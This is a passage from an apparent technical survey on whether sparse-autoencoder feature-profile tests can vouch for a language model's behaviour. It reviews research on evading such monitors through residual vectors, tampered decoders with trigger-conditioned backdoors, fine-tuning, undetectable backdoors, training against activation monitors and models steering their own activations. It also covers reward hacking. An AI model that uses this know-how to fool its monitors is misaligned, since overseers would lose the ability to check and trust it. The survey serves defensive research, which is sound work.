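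A feature's influence on the model's output also depends on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers features that respond to one particular token, in six language models and three families of SAE. Ablating such a feature generally lowered the model's score for its token. But for the same token, the score could depend heavily on the feature from one SAE family, while the feature from another was locally redundant.

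Features that look important can be specific to a single training run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE retrained from a different random start. About 27 of 50 randomly chosen features had none. Much of the damage seems to have come from disrupting the balance between features that partly cancel each other, not from deleting a concept. A tester who builds a profile from the features with the largest ablation effects could therefore be tracking quirks of the SAE.

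In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found no single feature that worked as a control switch, and their strongest ablations tended to produce incoherent text.

### Restoring a behavior while its features stay clamped

Cui and colleagues looked for cases in which a set of features does not determine the model's behavior. They clamped the features, left the residual in place, and kept only the examples in which the model showed the behavior without the clamp but not with it. Then, with the clamp still on, they added a vector of limited length to the activation and checked whether the behavior came back. In a stricter version, the added vector could not point along the clamped features' encoder directions.

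One setting used a benchmark in which linear probes detect concepts in biographies and product reviews. For each concept, the benchmark zeroes a set of related features, and the probe then often stops detecting the concept.

| | Any added vector | Vector kept away from the ablated features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases where the probe detected the concept again | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| Average reactivation of the ablated features | 0.013 | 0.002 |
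| Share of cases where the probe did so with every ablated feature still off | 0.103 | 0.680 |

Without the restriction, most recoveries switched at least one ablated feature back on. With the restriction, roughly nine in ten left them all off, and the overall recovery rate fell only slightly. That rate ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 across the four datasets.

The outcome measured here is a linear probe's score rather than the model's output. That score depends on only one direction, so a well-chosen vector can usually raise it while leaving a few selected features unchanged. The result shows that those features didn't capture everything the probe could detect, which is a fairly weak conclusion about behavior.

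The name-identification experiment comes closer to keeping features fixed while behavior changes. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. Cui and colleagues clamped features that favored the right name, which made the model prefer the wrong name on 37 prompts. Adding a vector restored the right answer on all 37. In the stricter version of the experiment, the clamped features did not measurably reactivate in most recoveries.

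Suppressed behavior also returned in two safety-related settings. The clamp made a model fail questions it could otherwise answer in one setting and refuse requests in the other. In the refusal setting, the reconstruction residual accounted for most of the effect.

These cases refute the claim that the selected features determined the outcome. They are weaker evidence that the model had a second route of its own. Cui and colleagues chose each vector for one example, aiming to recover the original behavior, so the vector may have supplied the answer instead of restoring a route the model would otherwise use. This distinction matters less for an overlap test, because in either case later layers responded to a part of the activation that the selected features didn't measure.

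A more serious limit is that the researchers altered activations directly, with full access to the model, and nobody showed that any text produces the altered activations. The researchers describe the method as a diagnostic, not a deployable attack. The vectors were sometimes small, averaging about 5% of the activation's length in one set of tests.

The clamp also covered only selected features and left the many others free to change, whereas an overlap test compares the whole profile. In the refusal experiment, changes in those other features restored the behavior in only 2 of 24 cases, which suggests that they contributed little there. But this doesn't show that the whole profile stayed the same.

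The experiment also doesn't show whether recovery would survive a clamp on every feature. When Cui and colleagues clamped more features in one setting, the model's outputs still lost the imposed behavior. However, the share of outputs that resembled what the model had originally written fell from 15 of 17 with five features clamped to 8 of 64 with 61 clamped. The researchers attribute this to broad clamps damaging the model. That is plausible, but such damage would make the test uninformative when many features are clamped, which is where its result would matter most for an overlap test.

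In the main refusal experiment, 23 of 24 outputs counted as recovered, but only 15 resembled the originals. The other recovered outputs no longer looked like refusals, but some could have been malformed or off topic. The samples were also small, and a perfect score on 37 prompts is statistically compatible with a true recovery rate of about 91%. The models tested were small by 2026 standards. A few exceptions are still enough to refute the claim that the features determine behavior, but how often they occur is unknown.

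### The size of the residual and its effect on the model

If the residual were noise that later layers ignored, an overlap test could afford to leave it out. Published scores can make it look small enough to ignore. The SAEs that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But nearly 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, dominated by a few extremely large values, and an SAE can reconstruct one direction almost perfectly. If $w$ is the share of variance along that direction, then

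$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen, the SAE left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance. The large values in such models often change little with the input, so the difference between two requests probably lies mainly outside the dominant direction.

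Much of the work on what the residual contains starts from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested how much of it one can predict by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix $M$:

$$e \approx M h.$$

If an SAE lacks a feature, that feature's direction should remain in the residual, scaled by the feature's strength, and a matrix should be able to approximately recover this term. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, predicting the residual this way accounted for 15% to 72% of its variation, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the rest is less like a sum of features.

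The evidence for dividing the residual into predictable and unpredictable parts is suggestive but not strong. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part. Features from the unpredictable part also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of how easily they could be described. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the 2024 figures are averages over coordinates, so they don't establish that most of each individual residual is predictable.

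Both parts of the residual affect the model. Running a model on SAE reconstructions makes its predictions worse, and Engels and colleagues found that adding back either part recovered the lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Earlier work they review found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harms predictions more than a random change of the same length. The gap disappeared when researchers instead compared the replacement with a change in the direction from one real activation to another. So the residual affects the model about as much as an ordinary difference between two inputs.

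*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that ablating the residuals in the part of Gemma 2 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects completely destroyed its performance. The experiment alone doesn't show why. The residual might contain concepts that the SAE missed, or it might mostly correct mistakes in the SAE's reconstruction. A commenter on the post asked whether the predictable or the unpredictable part of the residual was responsible.

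This uncertainty matters for circuit analysis but much less for an exact feature match. Two inputs with the same code have the same reconstruction, including its errors, so any difference between their residuals is a real difference between their activations, even if most of each residual only corrects the reconstruction's errors.

The survey notes that some methods build a replacement for a model out of sparse features, then add the residuals as extra terms so that its output exactly matches the original's on a given prompt. Because adding the residuals guarantees the match, it isn't evidence that the features account for the computation.

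### The information that SAEs leave out

Several studies have looked for specific information that SAE features miss. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in requests. Probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on requests written in styles absent from the training set. On those new styles, probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse, which suggests that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. If so, an overlap test could match an unsafe request to a safe one.

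*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* studies detectors that use a model's activations to judge whether a document was in the model's fine-tuning data. Detection was weaker on SAE reconstructions than on full activations, but detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. The residual was the better source in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model architectures. Simple explanations such as document length and word counts didn't account for the pattern. The study didn't test whether the model's later layers use this signal, so it doesn't establish that the signal affects behavior.

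Theory gives one reason why such information escapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares a cue that lies along one direction with a signal spread evenly over $k$ directions. A TopK code that keeps $K$ features can represent the cue with one of them. Of the spread-out signal, it captures at most a share of about

$$\frac{K \log k}{k}.$$

With 50 active features and a signal spread over 4,096 directions, the share is about 10%. The proof assumes that feature directions are all at right angles to each other, which isn't true of real SAEs, but intuitively, a short list of features is a poor record of a signal made up of many small parts. If a model represents a behavior with such a signal, two inputs could differ greatly in that behavior and still have similar feature profiles.

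Training doesn't necessarily add a missing concept to the dictionary either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which no small adjustment would improve an SAE. A concept can remain in the residual of such an SAE if it varies widely while each existing feature is off. A heavier penalty on active features keeps profiles short, but it also lets more structure stay outside them. The conditions also failed for SAEs trained on web text when the researchers tested them on code. An overlap test may therefore miss the most on text unlike the SAE's training data, and an optimized input is likely to be such text.

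Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so it is hard to say how many of them an SAE misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial data from known features, and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than the artificial data, so the 9% figure shouldn't be applied to real models.

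### Attempts to shrink the residual

Engels and colleagues found that enlarging the dictionary mainly reduces the predictable part of the reconstruction error. In the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly. A tester can therefore use a small SAE to estimate where a large one will reconstruct badly, and treat matches there with more suspicion.

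Training SAEs on a narrower range of text also reduces what they miss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller residual than Google's general-purpose SAEs, and less of it was predictable from the activation. This means the general-purpose SAEs had missed structure that an SAE could have learned. A hospital that receives only medical questions could use clinical SAEs to get more complete profiles, but an attacker could still send non-medical text.

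*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a series of SAEs, each on the residual of the one before it. An overlap test could include the features of every SAE in the series, which would leave less unmeasured space for someone trying to match a tested profile. But the last SAE still leaves a residual, and a longer list of active features may make the profile less stable when a user harmlessly rewords a request.

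### The altered decoder

Ahlers and colleagues changed behavior without using the residual. Their altered decoders made a model insert the unrequested "Hello World" line at rates that varied by layer. They tested each layer separately on 139 programming tasks that they had not used to alter the SAE.

| Model | Layers tested | Tasks with the line, median layer | Lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
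| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 92.4% | 84.2%, 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 87.8% | 66.9%, 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.1% | 50.4%, 97.8% |

The line also ran in most cases when the researchers executed the program. Gemma's and Qwen's programs solved their tasks about as often with the tampered decoders as with the original SAEs. Llama's programs solved their tasks more often with the tampered decoder, but still much less often than when the model runs without an SAE.

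The researchers then ran standard SAE quality tests at three layers per model. On most of them, the altered SAE looked much like the original:

- The average number of active features differed by less than 0.008.
- The reconstruction error rose by at most 0.5% for Gemma, 2.8% for Llama and 4.2% for Qwen.
- Two tests of how well people can control concepts through the features, each ablating 20 of them, changed by at most 0.011 and 0.006.

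Loss recovered is 100% if a model predicts text as well with the SAE inserted as without it. It changed by about half a percentage point or less for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen it fell by 3.7 and 1.1 points at two layers, and from 76.8% to 60.5% at layer 19. Someone with a trusted copy of the original SAE would notice that drop, but others might not, because loss recovered for the untampered Qwen SAEs ranged from 21.5% to 76.8% across the three layers.

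None of this affects a monitor that only reads the features. When the SAE's output does go back into the model, the features stay fixed until the altered system writes a different token from the original. The altered SAE replaces the output of one layer, starting at the last token of the prompt. The activations that layer computes at any position depend on the text so far and on the layers up to that point, none of which the attacker has changed. As long as both systems have produced the same text, the SAE receives identical activations and produces identical codes at every position. Once the texts differ, the activations differ too, and so do the features.

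The features match exactly on the prompt, so an overlap test at that layer would give a Jaccard index of 1, even if it also compared activation strengths. The model would still write a different program. Later layers receive the altered reconstruction from the last prompt token onward, so a second, untampered SAE at one of those layers could detect a difference before the text changes.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers made the insertion depend on whether a line in the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2023. With the altered SAE at layer 6 of Gemma, the model made the insertion in 98.6% of tasks for 2024 and never for 2023. Most layers didn't reliably separate the two years. In the median layer, the system behaved as intended in both years on only 9% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model. Where the method did work, it came close to mimicry with ordinary text.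 The two prompts differ by one digit, so their feature profiles may well be similar enough for a clean test result on the 2023 prompt to cover the 2024 prompt. Ahlers and colleagues didn't measure that similarity.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Cui and colleagues | Ahlers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Selected features, at or near their clamped values | The full code of any given activation, and the model itself |
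| Changed | The activation, by adding a vector | The decoder, and so the reconstruction that later layers receive |
| Could an input alone bring it about? | Unknown, since nobody searched for such a text | Not with an untampered SAE; with the altered one, ordinary requests are enough |

Ahlers and colleagues achieved the closer match, but the weakness they exploited is narrower. Their result shows that later layers can use a code only after a decoder turns it back into an activation, so a tester who checks only the codes hasn't checked the decoding step. It doesn't show that the original model treats two inputs with the same code differently. The altered system also differs from the one that produced the original test results. If the tester had evaluated the model with the altered SAE in place, the extra line would have appeared in most programs. The cue-dependent version is harder to catch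 this way because the tester would have to try the right cue.

Cui and colleagues left the SAE and the model's weights unchanged, which makes their result more relevant to an attacker who can only send text. But the states they studied are artificial, because the clamp forces features to values that the prompt wouldn't have produced, and the added vector then moves the activation again. An overlap test compares profiles produced by running a model on text without such interventions, so its reference profiles would never include a clamped one.

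To have the same effect, a text would have to reproduce the whole profile, not just a few selected features, and also place the right difference in the residual. Any change to a text affects many positions and layers together, so an attacker couldn't adjust one activation and leave the rest alone, as Cui and colleagues could. This may make such texts rare, or even impossible for some behaviors. But an attacker could also hide a difference at tokens that the profile omits.

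## Whether a model could show familiar features over a different computation

Ahlers and colleagues needed an altered decoder to separate features from behavior. A change in the model could have the same effect with an untampered SAE and ordinary text. It could happen in several ways:

- Training changes what the model does with its features, while the features still respond to the same inputs and keep their labels.
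- Training rewards the model for producing a familiar profile.
- The model shapes its own activations as it runs, with no change to its weights.

### Features that keep their labels through fine-tuning

In an extreme case, a developer could record feature profiles at layer 20 of a 36-layer model and then fine-tune only layers 21 to 36. Layer 20 would produce the same activations as before on any text, so every profile and residual would match its old version exactly. But the model's behavior could change in any way that retraining those 16 layers allows. Using an overlap test to apply a result from one input to another assumes that the model hasn't changed, and even a perfect match doesn't show that this is true.

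Fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, and researchers use SAEs to track the effects. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls SAEs particularly effective for tracking how features shift between training stages. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B on four tasks while keeping the model's published SAEs fixed. The paper treats any change in a feature's output as a real change in the model's representations. That is sound, but unchanged feature outputs don't show that the model is unchanged, because the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct and the weights of later layers can still change.

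There is some evidence that fine-tuning mostly puts existing parts to new use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. A neuron here is a single unit in a feedforward block that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Some of the fine-tuned models had hidden triggers, and others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow task.

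If the same holds for SAE features as for neurons, a feature's label from the base model could stay accurate while the feature's role in the model's behavior changes. Comparing neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, so someone with both versions of the model could detect the change.

The same study covers unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge. It used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that some unlearned models picked the right letter about 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It also reports that the researchers then took away the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers.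 In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

凤凰网 describes two mechanisms. In some models, cybersecurity text causes a disturbance that spoils the calculation, much as a hidden trigger would. In others, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers, and later layers suppress it. With two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, restoring just a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

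Suppression near the output is a bigger problem for an overlap test. A profile from the middle layers could look much as it did before unlearning, although the model now answers differently. This is a conjecture, because the figures cover neurons and answer probabilities, not how far SAE profiles overlap before and after unlearning. But suppressing knowledge without removing it seems to be common. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that an unlearning technique applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it. Deleting a module to which training had routed the knowledge worked about as well as never training on that knowledge.

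However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations. Simple tools can detect these biases and reveal the subject. A tester who has the base model could therefore check for retraining before trusting an earlier feature profile. The traces may be fainter after the broad training that commercial models receive, and nobody had trained the models in the study to conceal them.

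### Clear labels in random networks

Experiments with random networks weaken the argument that a feature with a clear label must reflect something the model has learned, and that matching many such features is therefore still good evidence about the model's processing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of the SAEs' components at or near random values. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

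| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, one language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Features close to random directions still received descriptions such as words for kindness and positive traits.

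Even the mildest constraint leaves plenty of room to learn, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 0.6 of its length in directions learned during training. SAEs with a fully frozen encoder or decoder explained only about 60% of the variance. With a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of one SAE's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. In one setting, however, an SAE with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at finding concepts, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual metrics, not of SAEs. In their artificial data, three kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%.

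*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomizes the language model instead of the SAE, and finds that automated interpretability scores do not separate the random model's SAE features from a trained model's. A likely reason is that a network with random weights still produces similar activations for similar text, so an SAE can find features for words and topics even though the network has learned no computation.

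A label summarizes only which inputs activate a feature. A feature's effect on the output can differ between models, just as it can differ between inputs. For example, later layers in one model might use a feature labeled "questions about drug doses" to add a safety warning, while later layers in a fine-tuned copy use it to leave the warning out. If the same texts activate the feature in both models, it gets the same label and interpretability score.

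The features also depend on the choice of SAE. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simple case, a linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has columns of length one at right angles to each other. If $Q$ is any rotation, the decoder $W' = WQ$ gives exactly the same reconstructions, because

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}.$$

The code, however, changes from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. With two features and a 45-degree rotation, the code $(1, 1)$ becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, so one feature is active instead of two. A probe that reads the whole code loses nothing because it can undo the rotation, but an overlap test can't undo it because it counts individual entries.

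Real SAEs also have to be sparse, which rules out most rotations but still leaves more than one possible set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. The starting weights affected TopK SAEs more than ReLU SAEs. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

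A match is still somewhat informative, since two inputs that share most of their features probably have something in common. But the feature labels add little evidence that the model is running the same computation the tester saw before.

### Training that rewards the profile

Suppose a developer rewards overlap with tested profiles during training, hoping to encourage familiar behavior. Training can raise the overlap without making the behavior familiar, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. It only has to change the activations until the fixed encoder outputs a familiar profile, and the rest of the computation can use the thousands of directions that the active features leave free. Training also has more freedom than a search for adversarial text, because it can change the activations that a given text produces.

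In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner found that models trained against activation monitors learned to evade some but not others. Matching a whole feature profile is a stricter requirement than evading a monitor, so this result doesn't establish that training could reliably produce close matches. But it is a reason not to train a model on the overlap score if anyone intends to rely on that score afterwards.

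### Undetectable backdoors

A malicious trainer could do more than reward a score. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their two main results differ in how much the tester can see.

If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, the construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a check for whether one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest. If it does, the model gives whatever output the trainer chose. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester without the key has a negligible probability of finding an input on which the altered model and the original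 differ.

The other result holds even if the tester can inspect every weight and the training data, but it covers a much simpler kind of model, with one layer of random features and a trained layer on top. The trainer draws the random features from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. To tell that distribution from the normal one, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, related to those behind some quantum-resistant encryption. Anyone who knows the secret direction can flip the model's answer with a slight change to the input.

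An SAE profile takes little time to compute, so the theorem, under its conditions, rules out detecting the backdoor with an efficient audit based on profiles. If a model from an untrusted trainer meets those conditions, no set of clean profiles could certify that the model has no backdoor.

The theorem shows that a trainer with a secret key can do this, but not that ordinary training, in which nobody chooses a key, tends to produce anything similar. Someone who can read the weights might also be able to see the signature check, and the result that holds even under such inspection doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

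The proofs concern a tester who looks for the backdoor without having an input that triggers it. An overlap test at run time has an advantage over that tester because it examines the input the attacker has sent. If the trigger changes the activations in a way that the features capture, the test could reject the input even though no earlier audit could have found the backdoor. This possibility is a reason to test at run time, but Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that the features will capture the change.

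### Models that change their own activations

A model that could adjust its own activations while running wouldn't need a malicious trainer to show familiar features over a different computation. Researchers have tested for this ability with neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose one direction in the activations, such as the one that best separates descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labeled by where its activations lay along that direction, and asked it to imitate one of the labels. When the model wrote its own sentence, its activations moved toward the requested label. When the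 researchers chose the sentence instead, the effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Control was better in larger models and for directions with a clear meaning.

Even when the sentence is fixed, the model may be preparing to write something afterward that fits the label, and the activations may reflect that plan. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025) has a similar limitation but tries to reduce it by telling the model to write nothing else. The researchers asked Claude models to write a sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing or not to think about it. The activations represented the word more strongly when the models were told to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as a direct instruction.

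In Claude Opus 4.1, the difference mostly arose in the second half of the layers and had faded by the last one, so it had practically no effect on the output. This is relevant to mimicry because it means a model can hold a concept in its activations without any sign of it in the text. But the researchers call the mechanism highly imperfect. In a separate test of whether a model can detect its own state, they added a concept to Opus 4.1's activations, and the model noticed and named it in only about 20% of trials. A model that can't read its features reliably will have trouble adjusting them.

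The location of such a concept also varies. In *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), researchers told two models that handle both text and images to think of an object while copying a neutral sentence, then turned the activations at each token into pictures. In Show-o2, 97 of the 105 readings that showed the object came from the word "the". In HunyuanImage-3.0, 12 of 13 came from the final period. A profile taken at the final token might therefore include the extra concept in one model but not in the other.

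Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, designed a stricter test. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received only an unexplained score after each turn. The researchers compared sessions that rewarded opposite ends of the same scale, using four models, three datasets and five layers. Of the 120 tests, which covered both activations and the models' own ratings of the sentence, 45 showed a significant effect in the right direction. The significant results clustered in one dataset and one model, and every effect was below 0.5 standard deviations, a size at which two bell curves still overlap by about 80%.

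Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, and scaled each so that 100 points covered the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences. They subtracted the drift that occurred with random scores from the results of every session with real ones.

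| Model | Writes its own sentences, after 20 turns | Repeats a fixed sentence, after 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 points | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not tested | 1.1 |
| Seven other models | within 1 (three tested) | within 0.2 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first gives the movement in the instructed direction, while the second gives the gap between sessions with instructions to raise the score and sessions with instructions to lower it. The large effects don't require access to activations. When a different model wrote the sentences and saw the scores, it moved the scores by similar amounts, so the writers had probably learned which sentences score well.

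That explanation does not apply when the sentence is fixed, and the remaining effect is small. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This figure is an average over all 42 scores, so some may have moved further.

Baldelli and colleagues then replaced these scores with six monitors for properties such as deception, and used sentences that the monitors already flagged. One of eight models raised the monitors' scores by about a point, but none lowered them on average as instructed. Letting the models reason first had no lasting effect. By their account, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Nearly every model could make a concept easier to detect in its activations when asked to think about it, but models asked not to think about it only made it as hard to detect as when it isn't mentioned.

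### The distance from a whole profile

To mimic the tested profile, a model would have to both switch on features from the tested input and switch off features that the new input normally activates. With 50 active features and a pass mark of 0.6 on the Jaccard index, as in the earlier example, the new input must share 38 features with the tested one. If the index starts at 0.13, Karne's average for unrelated sentences, the two inputs share about 12. The model would have to switch on 26 features and switch off another 26 at the same time, while still doing the task that the new input's usual features normally accompany.

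In the fixed-sentence experiments, models moved one score at a time, and only slightly. Most of them had many turns of feedback that a deployed model wouldn't get. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation flips only features that are already close to their cutoff. Control was also imprecise. In Ji-An and colleagues' main experiment, prompts aimed at one direction also moved others, and the directions that explain the most variance usually responded better to prompts aimed at other directions than to prompts aimed at them.

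These results may not carry over to SAE features, which none of the neurofeedback studies tested and which Ji-An and colleagues leave for future work. Directions with a clear meaning were easier to control, so some features may be easier targets than most of Baldelli and colleagues' scores. The models in the newest study were also fairly small, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, and its researchers don't rule out that more capable models would do better.

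A model can produce the wanted features more easily if it writes text before the tester takes the profile, because it can choose words that activate them. The largest effects all came from free writing, and Ji-An and colleagues expect evasion in practice to resemble that condition more than the fixed-sentence one. People can read the text, but words chosen to activate harmless features may also look harmless.

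## Checks that are harder to satisfy by imitation, and current practice

An overlap test compares short lists of features, usually from one layer and a few token positions, and every way of misleading it relies on something those lists leave out. A tester can measure some of what is missing, but nobody appears to have tried these extra measurements against a search for inputs with matching profiles, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

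### Comparing residuals

Two activations are identical if they have the same feature strengths and the same residual. Comparing residuals as well as feature strengths covers the part of the activation that restored the suppressed refusals in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

The simplest measure is the length of the difference, $\|e - e'\|$. But the residual has no labels, so a tester who sets limits on both features and residuals gains little over comparing the activations directly. Length also gives every direction equal weight, regardless of how much that direction affects later layers.

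It makes more sense to weight the difference by its effect. Let $g$ be one number that summarizes the behavior, such as the log-odds of refusing, and let $\nabla g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. Then

$$\nabla g \cdot (e - e')$$

estimates how much the difference in residuals changes the behavior. In the three-feature example, the gradient is $(0, 0, 10)$ and the residuals differ by $(0, 0, 0.8)$, so the estimate is 8, which is the whole difference between the two outputs. The calculation takes one backward pass through the later layers. In a real network it holds only for small differences, and the tester has to know which behavior to ask about. A difference that makes a model reveal a password may have no effect on the log-odds of refusal.

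### Matching more layers and positions

Comparing every position at several layers makes it harder to hide a difference at a position or layer the test doesn't check. Feather and colleagues' metamers usually differed from the originals at the stages before the matched one. Li and colleagues never tried to match several layers with the same edit.

The main drawback is that harmless inputs would be rejected. A 20-token prompt gives 720 activations in Qwen3-8B. If each comparison passed a harmless paraphrase with probability 0.99, independently, all 720 would pass only 0.07% of the time. Real comparisons are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be much higher, but a tester would still have to tolerate some mismatches. Allowing 10% of comparisons to fail would let an attacker change 72 activations freely. Paraphrases also differ in length, so their token positions don't line up one to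 one.

One alternative is to track a model's activations as it writes. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compresses the activations into a few variables and learns how they change over time. Qu built a monitor for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Qu built it from an early version of a coding model, without model-written examples of hacking, and it still detected hacking after further training had made it more common. However, that training rewarded the exploit and gave the model no reason to make its activations imitate a normal trajectory.

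### Intervening on the shared features

A feature can have the same strength on two inputs and a different effect in each. To find out, a tester can remove the feature from both and compare what happens. For a feature with strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i(x) = g(h) - g(h - z_i d_i).$$

The tester computes this for every shared feature on both inputs and compares the two lists. If a feature for drug doses raises the log-odds of a safety warning by 3 on the tested input but does not raise them on the new one, the shared feature is no evidence that the new input will get a warning.

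With 38 shared features, the check takes 38 extra runs of the later layers for each input. A gradient approximates all the effects at once, but less accurately for large changes. A tester could also focus on the features most likely to matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior, though the company asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

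Matching the effects of features should be harder than matching the features, because the effects also depend on the rest of the activation. But two inputs could agree on every feature's effect while something outside the features determines the answer. The tester therefore also needs to check the residual's effect, by running the later layers once on the activation $h$ and once on its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which leaves out the residual. If the answer changes, the features don't fully account for it.

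### Adding a second reading of the activation

A linear probe takes the whole activation as input, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Li and colleagues' experiments, probes mostly still identified a text's original subject after an edit changed the text's feature profile. Probes take little compute to run, but each one needs labeled examples and detects only a property that someone thought to train it for.

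*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that, on ordinary text, probes on SAE features did better than probes on raw activations when they used each feature's maximum over the text. Adding a prompt about the task significantly improved the raw-activation probes, especially with little training data or unfamiliar text. The reason to pair a probe with an overlap test is therefore more that the two miss different inputs than that the probe is accurate.

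The model's own neurons can be read without any extra training. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but tended to do worse than classifiers trained on labeled data. A feedforward block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a full record of those neurons leaves no residual for that block. But that record is far longer than an SAE's, and it omits what attention layers do.

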